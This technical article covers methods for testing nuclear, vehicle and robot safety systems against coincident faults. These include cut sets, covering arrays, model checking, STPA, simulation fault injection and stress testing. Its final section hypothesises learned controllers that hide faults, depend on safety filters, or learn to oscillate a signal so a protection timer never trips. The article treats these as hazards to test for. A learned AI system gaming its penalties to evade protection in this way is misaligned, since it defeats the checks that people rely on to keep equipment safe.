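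Take a safety bus with three possible supplies: a main line, an auxiliary line and a diesel. The bus loses power if the main line fails and neither of the others takes over. The switch to the auxiliary line needs a control battery. So does the diesel's breaker. Let M, X, E, K and B stand for failures of the main line, the auxiliary line, the diesel engine, its breaker and the battery. The bus is dead when:

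M and (X or B) and (E or K or B)

A *minimal cut set* is a set of failures that is enough to cause the event, but is no longer enough if any one failure is removed. The five basic failures in this tree can form 32 different sets, only three of which are minimal cut sets.

| Minimal cut set | Illustrative chance, once the main line has failed | The same, with the auxiliary line out for repair |
|---|---|---|
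| Main line, battery | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Main line, auxiliary line, diesel engine | 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| Main line, auxiliary line, diesel breaker | 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005 | 0.005 |

In normal operation, the battery is the most important part to test because both backups depend on it, even though it is the most reliable part in the table. A tester who combined only the two least reliable parts, the engine and the auxiliary line, would have missed it. While the auxiliary line is out for repair, a dead bus is about twenty times as likely, and the engine becomes the most important part to test.

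In 1985 the NRC considered whether its rules allowed plants to take unrelated pieces of equipment out of service at the same time without noticing that they belonged to the same cut set. The NRC's *Issue 117* divides the unavailability of each part into a share from failures and a share from tests or maintenance. Multiplying the two sums for parts A and B gives four terms:

(A_f + A_m)(B_f + B_m) = A_f B_f + A_f B_m + A_m B_f + A_m B_m

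The last term covers the time when both parts are out for planned work, which better scheduling could eliminate. NRC staff found this term in three cut sets at the Oconee 3 plant and eight at Grand Gulf. Removing it would have lowered the yearly core-melt frequency by a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ at Oconee 3 and 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ at Grand Gulf.

These may be underestimates. The staff noted studies suggesting that risk assessments understated outage times by up to a factor of five. If both parts' outage times were understated by that much, the last term would be 25 times too small. The NRC still dropped the issue because a broader programme on operating limits already covered it.

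Cattenom belongs to one of the middle terms, since one source was out for repair while the other had a hidden fault. Scheduling alone can't remove that combination. The NRC proposed a small control-room computer, similar to one used at British gas-cooled reactors, that recalculated the risk from the equipment actually in service. The reactor had to shut down quickly if the risk was above one threshold, could keep running indefinitely if it was below a lower one, and had a limited time if it was in between. Such a computer would not have accounted for the grease at Cattenom, but it might have warned staff how much the plant was relying on that diesel.

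Standard fault trees have a more basic weakness. They treat each failure as either present or absent, so they cannot distinguish a pipe break followed by a loss of grid power from the same two events in reverse order. The order mattered at both Surry and Forsmark. *Dynamic fault trees* add gates that require events to happen in a given order, but the analyst has to know which orders matter before drawing the gates.

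Minimal cut sets also assume that extra failures never help, but at Duane Arnold, losing a second transformer would have helped. An analyst who listed an accident plus the loss of one transformer as a cut set would assume that it also covered the loss of both, and might test only the loss of both because it looked more severe.

### Covering arrays

Software testers often use *covering arrays* instead, which need no estimates of likelihood. A covering array is a set of tests in which every pair of settings, or every triple, appears together at least once. This example has three parts, each either working or failed.

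| Run | Sensor | Battery charger | Breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working | Working | Working |
| 2 | Working | Failed | Failed |
| 3 | Failed | Working | Failed |
| 4 | Failed | Failed | Working |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of working and failed. There are eight possible runs, so this only halves the number of tests. The reduction grows quickly with the number of parts. For 20 parts with two states each, eight runs are enough to cover every pair.

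Whether testing pairs of faults is enough depends on how many conditions it takes to trigger a failure. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) studied failure reports from several kinds of software for the US standards institute NIST. In medical devices, a single condition triggered about two-thirds of the failures, and one or two conditions triggered 97 percent. In a web browser, one or two conditions triggered only 76 percent. No failure in their data needed more than six conditions.

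This is good evidence for testing pairs before larger combinations, but weaker evidence for testing only pairs, which might have missed about a quarter of the browser failures. The data also include only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so a failure that needs seven unusual conditions could be missing because it would rarely occur. The conditions were mostly software inputs and settings, whereas a plant's combinations include broken equipment and the time between faults.

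Covering arrays also have a serious drawback when the settings are faults, because they save runs by putting many faults into each one. In the usual eight-run array for 20 faults, one run has no faults and the other seven have about eleven each. If one of the eleven is a dead sensor, protection never receives the demand, and the run gives no information about the other ten. Engineers would also learn little from a plant failing with half its equipment broken. An extra fault can even make a run pass when it would otherwise have failed, as losing the other transformer would have done at Duane Arnold.

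One remedy is to limit the number of faults in each run. With at most five per run, 21 runs can cover all 190 pairs of 20 faults exactly once. When a run fails, staff can repeat it with fewer faults until they find the responsible pair. Repeating failed runs doesn't help if one fault hides another and the run passes.

It is safer to put exactly two faults in each run and use the covering array to vary the plant conditions. Suppose six conditions might affect the result, such as the reactor's power level and the strength of the grid, and each can take three values. Testing all 190 pairs of faults under every combination of conditions would take 138,510 runs. A covering array needs only 570 runs to test each pair of faults with every value of each condition, and to test every two values of different conditions together. At ten minutes per run, that is about four days of simulation. The tester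 also has to exclude impossible cases, such as a valve that is stuck open and stuck closed at once.

### Arrays for order

A *sequence covering array* does the same for the order of events. Any sequence and its reverse are enough to test every pair of events in both orders, but larger groups need more tests. In *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing*, Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012) give ten tests that cover every order of any three events out of six. Testing every possible sequence of all six events would take 720 tests.

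These ten tests count a sequence of events as covered even if other events occur in between. For example, a test that runs through events A to F in order covers A, then C, then F. This is reasonable if B, D and E make no difference, but any of them could hide an effect of A, C and F, much as extra faults can in an ordinary covering array.

The arrays also don't specify how long to wait between events. A tester who picked the moment at random from a minute-long period would have had a 1 in 120 chance of hitting the half-second window at Turkey Point, and would have needed about 360 attempts for a 95 percent chance of hitting it at least once. A few evenly spaced delays would probably have missed it too.

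Engineers can choose better delays by reading the logic. Every timer that finishes and every breaker that moves changes the state of the system, so tests should introduce the second fault just before and just after each of these steps. The earlier pipe-break example has four such steps before the grid fails, so eight tests would cover both sides of them, though the engineer would have to add others for the steps that follow the second fault. Automated search in simulation can look for timing windows that the drawings don't show.

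### Model checking

*Model checking* examines the logic itself instead of running a selected set of tests. An engineer describes the system as a set of states and writes a requirement, for example that if the bus has no grid power and the diesel is at full speed, the diesel's breaker closes within ten seconds. A program then checks every state the model can reach. If any path breaks the requirement, the program prints the path step by step, and engineers can use it directly as a test.

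To include faults, the engineer gives each part an extra variable that can change from working to failed at any moment. The program tries every combination, in every order and at every time step. Three timers with 100 steps each have a million combined states, and adding 20 faults that can each be present or absent multiplies that by about a million. Allowing no more than two faults at once leaves 211 possible sets of faults, which makes the search about 5,000 times smaller. The smaller search still covers everything that a test of timed pairs would cover, at every time step the model allows.

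Model checking has found real errors in nuclear control systems. *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation of nuclear instrumentation and control systems* (Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman, 2021) describes design errors from Finnish projects that could have made protection act without a demand. Model checking is well suited to finding such errors. An ordinary test usually starts with a demand and checks that protection acts, but a model checker can just as easily search for any path on which protection acts without one.

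When the program finds no problem, that result applies only to the model. If the model's clock moves in steps of one second, it may skip a half-second window. A model of Duane Arnold that treated voltage at the transformers as voltage at the safety buses would have repeated the designers' mistake, and the program would have found no problem. The program also misses faults that the engineer leaves out. A model of Forsmark would need to include the dependence of the diesel's speed measurement on the UPS, and engineers who knew to include it might have found the problem without the program.

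That last objection is easy to overstate, because engineers often know each connection without having traced them all through two faults and several timers. An independent verifier missed the flaw in the sequencer software at Turkey Point. That software is a small piece of logic with a clear requirement, so model checking suits it well.

### Looking for unsafe control actions

Analysts use *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA, to find how each control action could be unsafe, whether or not any part has failed. They first list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram showing which controllers, human or automatic, act on which equipment. They then ask four questions about each control action. The earlier cases contain an answer to each question for the action of connecting a diesel generator to a safety bus.

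| Question | Unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Could its absence be unsafe? | The diesel runs but does not connect | Forsmark, where the speed measurement had no power |
| Could the action itself be unsafe? | The diesel connects to a bus full of running pumps | The original logic at Surry |
| Could it come too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The diesel connects before the residual voltage has fallen | Plants designed only for a simultaneous pipe break and power loss |
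| Could it stop too soon or go on too long? | The diesel trips to protect itself when no other supply is left | A low oil pressure trip in an emergency |

The analysts next look for reasons why a controller might take each unsafe action. Often the controller has wrong information about the equipment, such as a signal that grid power is available when the bus is dead. Each reason becomes a candidate for testing and usually specifies the plant condition and the timing as well as the faults, which is an advantage over a list of cut sets. This also lets analysts find a dangerous combination in which every part works as designed.

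Leveson and Thomas (2018) write in their *STPA Handbook* that STPA has found more causes than older methods in comparative studies. In some cases the system had already had an accident unknown to the analysts, and only STPA identified its cause. This is encouraging, but the summary comes from the people who developed and teach the method, and a longer list of causes is not necessarily better. STPA's results also depend heavily on how well the analysts know the plant.

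STPA gives no probabilities, so it can produce hundreds of scenarios without showing which to test first. It works best alongside the other methods. For example, an unsafe action from STPA can serve as the requirement for a model checker, or as the top event of a fault tree that ranks its hardware causes.

### Combinations that have to wait for real operation

Some combinations are easy to identify but hard to try in advance. One example is the alarm that again interrupted the restart at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa on 22 January. After about 600 factory tests and 900 simulations, the company traced the alarm to one of the three wires to a rod's motor, where the current occasionally rose slowly when the motor started. The delay was within the normal range, but the motor's power supply treated it as a broken wire and stopped the rod.

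According to TEPCO's *制御棒駆動機構電動機制御盤の警報発生に関する調査結果について*, the detection function came with new equipment in 2023, and nobody had chosen it to protect the motor or its power supply. A separate alarm for stuck rods had existed since the plant was built. The company therefore turned the function off for all the rods, then ran each rod's motor by itself to confirm that the starting current was normal.

A reactor start-up also involves withdrawing several rods at once, which the company said it could check only during the start-up itself. Testing the motors one at a time was still worthwhile, but it could not show whether motors that start together affect one another's current.

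## Injecting faults and searching for failures in simulation

Simulation is well suited to *fault injection*, the deliberate introduction of a fault to observe the response. Engineers can make a simulated plant lose a sensor, a pump and its grid supply within the same second without endangering anyone, and can repeat the run with the faults half a second further apart. Simulation can also cover combinations like the rod motors starting together at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, provided the model includes how one motor's starting current affects another.

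### What a scenario must specify

To define a single test, an engineer has to specify the type, location, size, start time and duration of each fault. A description such as "the pressure sensor fails and then the valve loses power" could fit thousands of different tests.

| | First fault | Second fault |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Delayed signal | Missing power |
| Place | Pressure sensor | Motor of the relief valve |
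| Size | 1 second late | Complete loss |
| Start | Before the run begins | When the valve is half open |
| Duration | The whole run | 3 seconds |

The scenario also needs an operating state, such as full power with one diesel generator out for repair. The second fault here starts at an event instead of a clock time, so the test still works if the plant responds faster or slower than expected. Event-based starts also make it easier to inject a fault within a narrow window, like the half-second at Turkey Point.

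*LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch, 2025) defines eight types of sensor fault. In its equations, h(t) is the healthy signal and f(t) is the signal the controller receives.

| Fault | Equation |
|---|---|
| Stuck | f(t) = b, a constant |
| Delayed | f(t) = h(t − τ) |
| Biased | f(t) = h(t) + b |
| Wrong gain | f(t) = g · h(t) |
| Noisy | f(t) = h(t) + n(t), with n random |
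| Drifting | f(t) = h(t) + d(t), with d changing slowly |
| Spiking | f(t) = h(t) + s(t), with s brief and large |
| Missing messages | f(t) = h(t) with probability p, otherwise zero or no value |

A simulated missing message can have different effects depending on whether the controller receives a zero or nothing. The controller may treat a pressure of zero as safely low, but if it receives nothing, logic that counts a lost signal as a vote to act, like the shutdown logic at Forsmark, will trip.

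### Simulation, real hardware and the real plant

In *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, a computer simulates the plant and sends sensor signals to a real protection unit. The unit sends commands back to the computer, which updates the simulated plant. Abboush and his coauthors used such a rig with a real engine control unit, a steering wheel and pedals, and a simulated petrol engine and vehicle. They injected faults by altering the messages between the parts, so they didn't have to change the control unit or the vehicle model.

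| | Pure simulation | Hardware in the loop | Real plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is real | Nothing, or only the control software | The protection unit and its timers | Everything |
| Speed | Often faster than real time, with many runs in parallel | Real time, one run per rig | Real time, usually during a shutdown |
| Possible faults | Anything in the model | Any signal to or from the unit | Only those that are safe and reversible |
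| Likely blind spot | Whatever the modeller left out | Errors in the simulated plant | Rare or destructive combinations |

A rig can also hide faults in the power supply. If engineers had tested Forsmark's diesel speed measurement on a bench with its own steady supply, they would not have seen it lose power along with the UPS. The rig has to simulate the plant's power supply too.

A rig is slow, so it makes sense to search for failures in pure simulation, repeat the worst cases on the rig, and confirm a few of them on the real plant.

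### Turning a requirement into a number

A pass-or-fail result gives a search little guidance, because a run that barely passed looks the same as one that passed easily. *Signal temporal logic*, a formal language for requirements on signals that change over time, can give each run a score called its *robustness*. The score is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. Its size shows how much the signals could change without changing the result.

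Take the requirement "if pressure exceeds P, the valve opens within 2 seconds". Let P be 100 bar, and count the valve as open at 80 percent or more. With pressure p and valve position v, the robustness is:

ρ = min over t of max[ (100 − p(t)) / 10, max over t ≤ s ≤ t + 2 of (v(s) − 80) / 10 ]

At each moment, the formula takes the larger of two margins: how far the pressure is below the limit, and how far past 80 percent open the valve gets within the next two seconds. Only one margin has to be positive, because the valve need not open while the pressure is low. The robustness of the run is the lowest value the formula gives at any moment. The engineer chooses how to scale the margins, and dividing by 10 makes 10 bar count the same as 10 percentage points of valve travel.

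The runs below are illustrative. In the second, the pressure signal arrives one second late, so the valve moves one second later.

| Second | Pressure, run 1 | Valve, run 1 | Score, run 1 | Pressure, run 2 | Valve, run 2 | Score, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 1.0 | 90 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 96 | 0 | 0.4 | 96 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 102 | 0 | 1.5 | 102 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 104 | 60 | 2.0 | 105 | 0 | 1.5 |
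| 4 | 101 | 95 | 2.0 | 106 | 60 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 97 | 100 | | 103 | 95 | |
| 6 | 94 | 100 | | 98 | 100 | |

Run 1 passes with a robustness of 0.4. In run 2, the pressure is over the limit at second 2 and the valve has only reached 60 percent by second 4. The two margins are −0.2 and −2, so the score is −0.2 and the run fails. Seconds 5 and 6 have no score because their two-second windows extend past the end of the run.

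Sampling once a second overstates both runs' scores. If the signals change steadily between samples, the true scores are about 0.05 and −0.34, so run 1 only just passed. The score also measures the margin in bars and percentages, not how late the valve was. A variant of robustness measures the margin in seconds, which may suit protection timers better.

### Minimising the number

The simplest search looks for the scenario with the lowest robustness.

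1. The engineer chooses what the search may change, such as the sensor delay and the start of the second fault, and sets a range for each.
2. The simulator runs a first scenario, perhaps one from a covering array, and the program computes its robustness.
3. An optimiser changes the values, and the simulator runs again.
4. The optimiser keeps changes that lower the score. In one common method, simulated annealing, it also keeps some that raise the score, but less and less often, so that it can climb out of a shallow dip.
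5. The search stops when the score falls below zero or the computing budget runs out.

This works well when the score changes gradually, as it does with the sensor delay above, but badly for faults like the breaker lockout at Turkey Point. Every start time outside the half-second window might give the same healthy score, leaving the optimiser no slope to follow. Engineers can add an intermediate quantity to the requirement, such as the time between a breaker's open and close orders, so that the score gets worse as the two orders get closer together in time.

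### Adaptive stress testing

The lowest-scoring scenario may also be unrealistic. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into another at the last moment, so a search can nearly always find a collision. Their method therefore searches for the most likely path to a failure.

1. The engineer gives a probability to each possible disturbance, such as sensor noise or another vehicle's movement.
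2. At each time step, a learning agent picks the disturbances and the simulator moves forward.
3. The agent's reward favours reaching a failure and using likely disturbances on the way.
4. After each run, the agent updates its estimate of how good each choice was. It then repeats promising choices more often while still trying neglected ones.
5. When the budget runs out, the method returns the likeliest failing path it has found.

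Suppose one path to failure requires a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and another requires three independent disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The second path has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so it is ten times more likely even though it requires more disturbances.

Lee and colleagues tried the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. They searched for near mid-air collisions between two or three aircraft. For simulators with hidden internal states, they used a form of tree search that controls only the simulator's random number generator, so the system under test could remain a black box.

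Researchers ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side to find cases in which only ACAS X failed. A plant that replaces old relays with a programmable sequencer, as Turkey Point did in 1991, could compare the two in the same way.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) later used adaptive stress testing to look for inconsistencies in the lateral paths that flight software predicted. It found more failures than the baseline methods, and the failures it found were more likely to occur.

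The weak point of the 2018 method is the probabilities it uses. It assumes that disturbances at different time steps are independent, although it lets their probabilities depend on the state of the simulation. It can therefore find a power loss caused by a pipe break only if the simulator makes a power loss more likely after the break. If an engineer entered the figure for a random power loss from the NRC's Issue 17, the method would rank a pipe break followed by a power loss very low.

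### Selecting faults with a Bayesian network

Another way to save time is to predict which faults are dangerous before simulating them. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes DriveFI, a tool that predicts dangerous faults with a *Bayesian network*, a model of how variables influence one another's probabilities. Jha and colleagues applied DriveFI to driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu.

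The number it watches is the *safety potential*, the distance the car can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe while this is above zero. The search has five steps:

1. Take a moment in a simulated drive when the car is safe.
2. Pick a fault that changes one variable, such as the throttle command.
3. Fix that variable at its faulty value in the network, and predict the car's next speed and position.
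4. Recalculate the safety potential, and keep the fault if it is now zero or less.
5. Inject the selected faults in the full simulator to see which ones really cause a hazard.

In one example, another car changed lanes and cut the safety potential from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car could no longer stop in time. The same fault might have done no harm a few seconds earlier.

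Simulating all 98,400 possible faults would have taken 615 days. DriveFI picked out 561 of them in less than four hours, and 460 of those caused hazards in the simulator. 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards.

That comparison probably overstates DriveFI's advantage. If the 460 hazards came from the list of 98,400, then 5,000 random picks from the same list should have found about 23. So the random injections were presumably milder on average, and at least some of them changed only a single bit in the processor. The software recalculates its commands many times a second and smooths them, so such a brief error usually disappears. Even so, cutting 615 days to four hours is a large reduction, and about four in five of the selected faults proved hazardous.

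DriveFI changes one variable at a time, so it would have to be extended to search for coincident faults. Its Bayesian network would also have to represent any timers or lockouts through which the first fault affects the second.

### Fault tests written by a language model

Two more recent studies choose the faults in advance instead of searching for them. In the November 2025 study that defined the eight sensor faults, Abboush and colleagues used language models to turn written safety requirements into fault tests. They had 134 requirements, 97 about sensors and 37 about actuators such as brakes.

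The model first sorted the requirements into these two groups. For each sensor requirement, it then marked which of five sensors should fail. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 88 percent on the sorting and 97.5 percent on choosing the sensors. (F1 combines the share of the model's choices that were right with the share of the right choices that it found.) Phi-4, a smaller model that can run on a company's own computers, reached 96.6 percent on the second task, but scored zero when eight examples made the prompt too long for it.

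These scores are less impressive than they look, because the model chose only the place of each fault and a test engineer set the time. One sample requirement describes what the car should do if the throttle and brake actuators fail together, so the model only had to pick out those two parts. Such matching saves clerical work but is unlikely to reveal a combination that the writer of the requirements never considered. The team also allowed no more than two faults at once, a limit it attributes to ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics.

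In the rig tests, the system tolerated a delayed accelerator pedal sensor for the first 120 seconds of the drive, but the engine speed deviated unacceptably between 175 and 375 seconds. The effect of the fault therefore depended on when in the drive it was present.

The team then combined a delayed engine speed sensor with a stuck pedal sensor. The vehicle misbehaved from 170 to 300 seconds, except between 190 and 230 seconds, when it recovered. A test that checked the vehicle only at 210 seconds would have passed it. The study does not report results for either fault alone, so the misbehaviour may have come from just one of them. A test of two coincident faults needs four runs: one with no fault, one with each fault alone, and one with both.

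### Injecting faults into learned robot controllers

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, tested two learned controllers for a simulated two-armed robot on six tasks, such as handing over a block and opening a microwave. They injected eight types of fault, including hiding an object from the cameras, swapping two objects in the instructions, delaying one arm and letting go too early during a handover.

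EAST checks whether each fault took effect and whether the controller faced the hazard the test was meant to create. In a preliminary set of 1,600 injections, all the faults took effect, but only 1,230 exposed the controller to the intended hazard. Without the second check, the other 370 runs could have been mistaken for evidence of safe behaviour.

The main comparison gave each method 600 attempts.

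| | EAST | Random choice of valid tests | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid tests | 515 | 546 | 600 |
| Tests with a safety violation | 182 | 197 | 248 |
| Different kinds of safety failure | 27 | 39 | 8 |
| Combinations of task, controller and fault covered, out of 74 | 63 | 53 to 59 | 12 |

The fixed rule caused the most violations, but they were repeatedly of the same few kinds. EAST covered the most combinations, yet random choice found more kinds of failure. Tian and colleagues reasonably present broad coverage as EAST's main strength, but a tester looking mainly for new failures might do better with random choice.

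In 82 of the EAST runs, the robot completed its task despite a safety violation. In one case, the altered instruction told it to put the plate on the container instead of the container on the plate. The robot first released an object in the wrong place, then met the original goal. Checking only the final state would not have revealed the violation, much as ending a test recording too early would not have revealed the steam valves reopening at Cofrentes.

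Timing faults were especially harmful in the preliminary runs. All 200 early releases during a handover caused a violation, compared with 34 to 43 percent for the other types of fault. However, the early releases involved only one task.

EAST injects one fault per test, so it gives no evidence about coincident faults. It also counts an arm's delay in controller calls rather than seconds. To test a controller against a persistence timer, engineers would have to convert those calls into time. The study used only simulation, where contact forces and controller timing can differ from those of a real robot.

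### Checking the simulator against recorded events

All these methods can find only failures that the simulator can reproduce. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Robustness of Electrical Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2015), the proceedings of a 2014 workshop, describes how plant owners check their electrical models. EDF checks separately whether the program solves its equations correctly (*verification*) and whether those equations match the real equipment (*validation*). EDF accepts a tool only for the range of conditions in which its results agree with real tests or with another validated tool. After a major software change, it repeats all or part of both checks.

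At Forsmark, engineers compared their models with measurements from starting and loading the safety buses. They also used an event from 13 June 2008, when lightning about 50 kilometres from the plant halved the voltage for around 90 milliseconds. Rectifiers tripped because the angle between the phases was off by 8 degrees for more than 80 milliseconds. All eight of Unit 2's main circulation pumps then stopped, slowing faster than the safety analysis had assumed.

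A model can reproduce this only if it includes the rectifiers' own protection and its delay. A model that tracked only the size of the voltage would not have shown the trip, and one that calculated a new state every tenth of a second might not have either.

At the workshop, engineers from the software company ETAP and the Tennessee Valley Authority also described a method for simulating the broken phase at Byron. It calculates voltages and currents about half a second after the break, once they have settled. A user group found that similar calculations matched the Byron event within suggested margins of 5 to 10 percent. This supports using the method for a broken conductor, which stays broken, although the comparison comes from ETAP and users of its software. The method would not suit the lightning strike at Forsmark, which was over in a tenth of a second.

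ETAP's engineers said in 2014 that most standard short-circuit programs could not handle simultaneous faults. They were still extending their own program to combine a broken conductor with a short circuit.

Simulating the protection's timers can reveal problems even when no part has failed. Forsmark's engineers simulated a slow decline in grid voltage, starting at 85 percent of normal. At the rates studied, the voltage would take about 7 to 13 minutes to fall to 65 percent, when the diesels would receive their start order. But at Unit 3, the overload protection could begin disconnecting motors after only 48.9 seconds, minutes before the diesels started. The study led the plant to add undervoltage protection that acts after 10 seconds at 85 percent.

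A model that reproduces a past event may still be wrong about a different one. Forsmark's engineer noted that the disturbances that affected the plant had generally not been analysed beforehand. Searches increase the risk of error because they favour extreme conditions, which are often outside the range where anyone has checked the model. Engineers should therefore try to reproduce each failure a search finds in a more detailed model or on real equipment before redesigning anything.

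Engineers may have no option but to test real equipment. The procedure developed for the Oskarshamn plant in Sweden ends with full-scale equipment tests, partly because manufacturers are reluctant to supply detailed models. The procedure groups possible grid disturbances into 13 voltage and frequency profiles, which engineers can apply to the equipment one by one.

### Implausible faults and repeated failures

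Filtering out physically impossible faults is useful. When Tian and colleagues removed EAST's check on whether a fault's settings were physically possible, the share of valid tests fell from 81 to 61 percent. Filtering out unlikely faults is riskier. Before Surry, many engineers would have filtered out a pipe break followed half a minute later by a loss of grid power. It is safer to exclude only what is impossible and rank unlikely combinations low.

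Industries also differ in what they consider unlikely. According to the Oskarshamn procedure, grid companies regard a disturbance that happens once in a hundred years as extremely rare, while the nuclear industry considers it highly frequent. A grid company's list of plausible faults would therefore be too short for a reactor.

A search can also use up all its simulation runs on one weakness. DriveFI's 460 hazards came from only 68 of 7,200 moments, or about seven per moment. Some may have had a common cause, such as a car cutting in too closely. Testers can group failures by which parts failed, in what order, and which requirement the system violated, then tell the search to avoid groups it has already found. They can also fix the first failure and search again, but the fix may create new failures, so they also need to rerun the old cases.

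If the search then finds no more failures, there may be none left, or it may have missed some. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such methods generally cannot prove that no failure exists. The search also deliberately selects dangerous runs, so the share that fail is a poor guide to how often the system would fail in service. Estimating that rate requires a separate set of runs, drawn at random from realistic conditions.

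## How learned controllers interact with automatic protection

A learned controller can change how often protection has to act and which signals reach it. These effects depend on where in the system the learned part is, and one vehicle or plant can have learned parts in several places.

| Placement | Example | What testing has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Beneath conventional protection | A learned governor on a diesel generator, with the ordinary overspeed trip above it | Signals recorded from the learned controller during faults and replayed into the protection |
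| Inside the protection chain | Software that decides whether an object is in a car's path before the brakes act | False outputs, injected where the learned part passes on its estimate |
| Carrying out its own safe stop | A driverless taxi that pulls over when it can't continue | The faults that made the stop necessary, still present during the stop |

When a learned controller operates under conventional protection, the usual surveillance tests still show whether the trip works at its setpoint. But those tests mostly use steady or slowly changing signals, and the controller may produce very different ones.

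An ordinary setpoint test may be impossible when a learned component is part of the protection chain. Staff can raise a pressure signal until a relay trips, but they cannot simulate a pedestrian on an empty road by changing a single signal.

A safe stop relies on the same sensors, computers and power supply that may just have failed. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example in the middle of a junction.

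Four interactions between learned controllers and protection deserve testing, though the support for them is uneven.

| Interaction | Basis |
|---|---|
| The controller compensates for a fault and hides it | Proof and simulation, for a conventional controller |
| The controller behaves unpredictably under fault pairs absent from training | Reasoning |
| The controller comes to rely on protection that was always present in training | Simulated experiments, with mixed results |
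| The controller's oscillation keeps resetting a persistence timer | Reasoning, though a similar reset contributed to a real crash |

### Hiding a fault by compensating for it

Suppose a controller cools a tank through a valve that is normally half open, and flow is proportional to the opening. A blockage then cuts the flow by a third. The controller opens the valve to 75 percent, which keeps the temperature normal, so the temperature alarm does not sound. If a second fault then raises the heat by half, the valve would have to open to 112.5 percent, which is impossible, although either fault alone would have required only 75 percent.

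Ordinary controllers also hide faults in this way. A learned controller trained on many faults may compensate for more of them, and so hide more.

Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Detection-Control Games under Hidden Modes*, show mathematically how good control can slow down fault detection. Their system has a healthy mode and a degraded mode. A detector predicts each measurement under both modes and compares the predictions with the real value. It then updates z, the logarithm of the odds that the system is healthy:

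z(new) = z(old) + log(L₀ / L₁)

L₀ and L₁ are the likelihoods of the measurement in the healthy and degraded modes. A controller that quickly steadies the system in both modes makes the measurements predicted for the two modes nearly equal. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the measurement barely changes the odds that the system is degraded.

For example, suppose the detector starts with a 99 percent probability that the system is healthy and raises an alarm when the probability of a fault reaches 99 percent. The alarm comes after 19 measurements if each one moves z by 0.5 towards a fault, but after 184 if each one moves it by 0.05.

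Nguyen and Zhu found in simulation that a more sensitive detector partly solves the problem. Their method multiplies every step by a constant, including misleading steps caused by noise, so it might increase false alarms. They proved that the mechanism is real in a simple linear system with a conventional controller, but the proof doesn't establish how strong it would be in a learned controller.

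Testers can avoid much of this problem by recording the controller's commands as well as the quantity it controls. In the tank example, the valve position would reveal the blockage while the temperature still looked normal. Testers can also deliberately disturb the system slightly, because a degraded system responds differently from a healthy one, though this makes control a little worse during the test.

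### Fault pairs absent from training

Training a controller on 20 faults, one at a time, covers none of the 190 possible pairs. The controller may learn a rule that works only for single faults. With two pressure sensors, for instance, it could learn to discount whichever one disagrees with the other readings. If both sensors drift together, they still agree with each other, and the training included no such case.

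A conventional controller can fail in the same way, but engineers can read its logic and predict when it will. A learned controller has no written rules they can read to predict how it will respond to pairs of faults that were absent from its training.

Adding fault pairs to the training is an obvious remedy, but testers should keep some back for testing. If a controller trains on 150 pairs and then handles the other 40 well, that is some evidence it can cope with unfamiliar combinations. Testing it only on the 150 would not show this.

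### Relying on protection that was always there

Developers often train a controller with a *safety filter*, also called a shield, which checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a controller may come to depend on the filter and perform poorly without it.

In *FAITH* (2026), the task reward contains no safety term, so it does not directly discourage unsafe proposals that the safety filter will correct, though the controller does adapt to the corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats it as critical to use the same filter in training and in service, because the controller learns to work with that filter and avoid unnecessary overrides.

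A learned controller can work well with a safety filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained and used with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety limits. The proof doesn't apply if the filter fails.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) tested removing the shield after 1,000 training episodes. The controllers still performed better than ones that had never had a shield, and better still when the shield was phased out gradually. Some safety violations occurred even with gradual removal, while controllers that kept the shield had none. Training with a shield therefore seems to teach controllers some safe behaviour, but not enough to replace the shield.

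Reliance on the protection also matters because it makes demands more frequent. Suppose a protection system develops a hidden fault once in 500 years on average, and a yearly test finds it. The fault is then present about 0.1 percent of the time. If a demand comes once a century, an unprotected demand happens about once in 100,000 years. If the controller needs the protection every day, a demand will nearly always come before the test finds the fault, so the test is almost useless and an unprotected demand happens about once in 500 years.

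Developers can check whether a learned controller relies on its safety filter by switching the filter off in simulation and counting the controller's unsafe actions. In service, they can record how often the filter overrides the controller.

### Resetting a persistence timer

A protection system might act only once a signal has stayed above its limit for one second. If a learned controller makes the signal oscillate, with 0.8 seconds above the limit followed by 0.2 seconds below it, the timer resets on every dip. Protection never acts, although the signal is above the limit 80 percent of the time.

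A controller could learn this pattern in training if the developers penalised it for each trip but not for time spent above the limit. A delayed sensor could also cause the pattern by making the controller overcorrect and oscillate, and the same fault would then both create the danger and block the protection.

Other timer designs would catch this signal.

| Timer design | When it acts |
|---|---|
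| Resets to zero on every dip | Never |
| Counts down during a dip, as fast as it counts up | After 1.4 seconds |
| Adds up the time above the limit over the last two seconds, and acts at one second | After 1.2 seconds |

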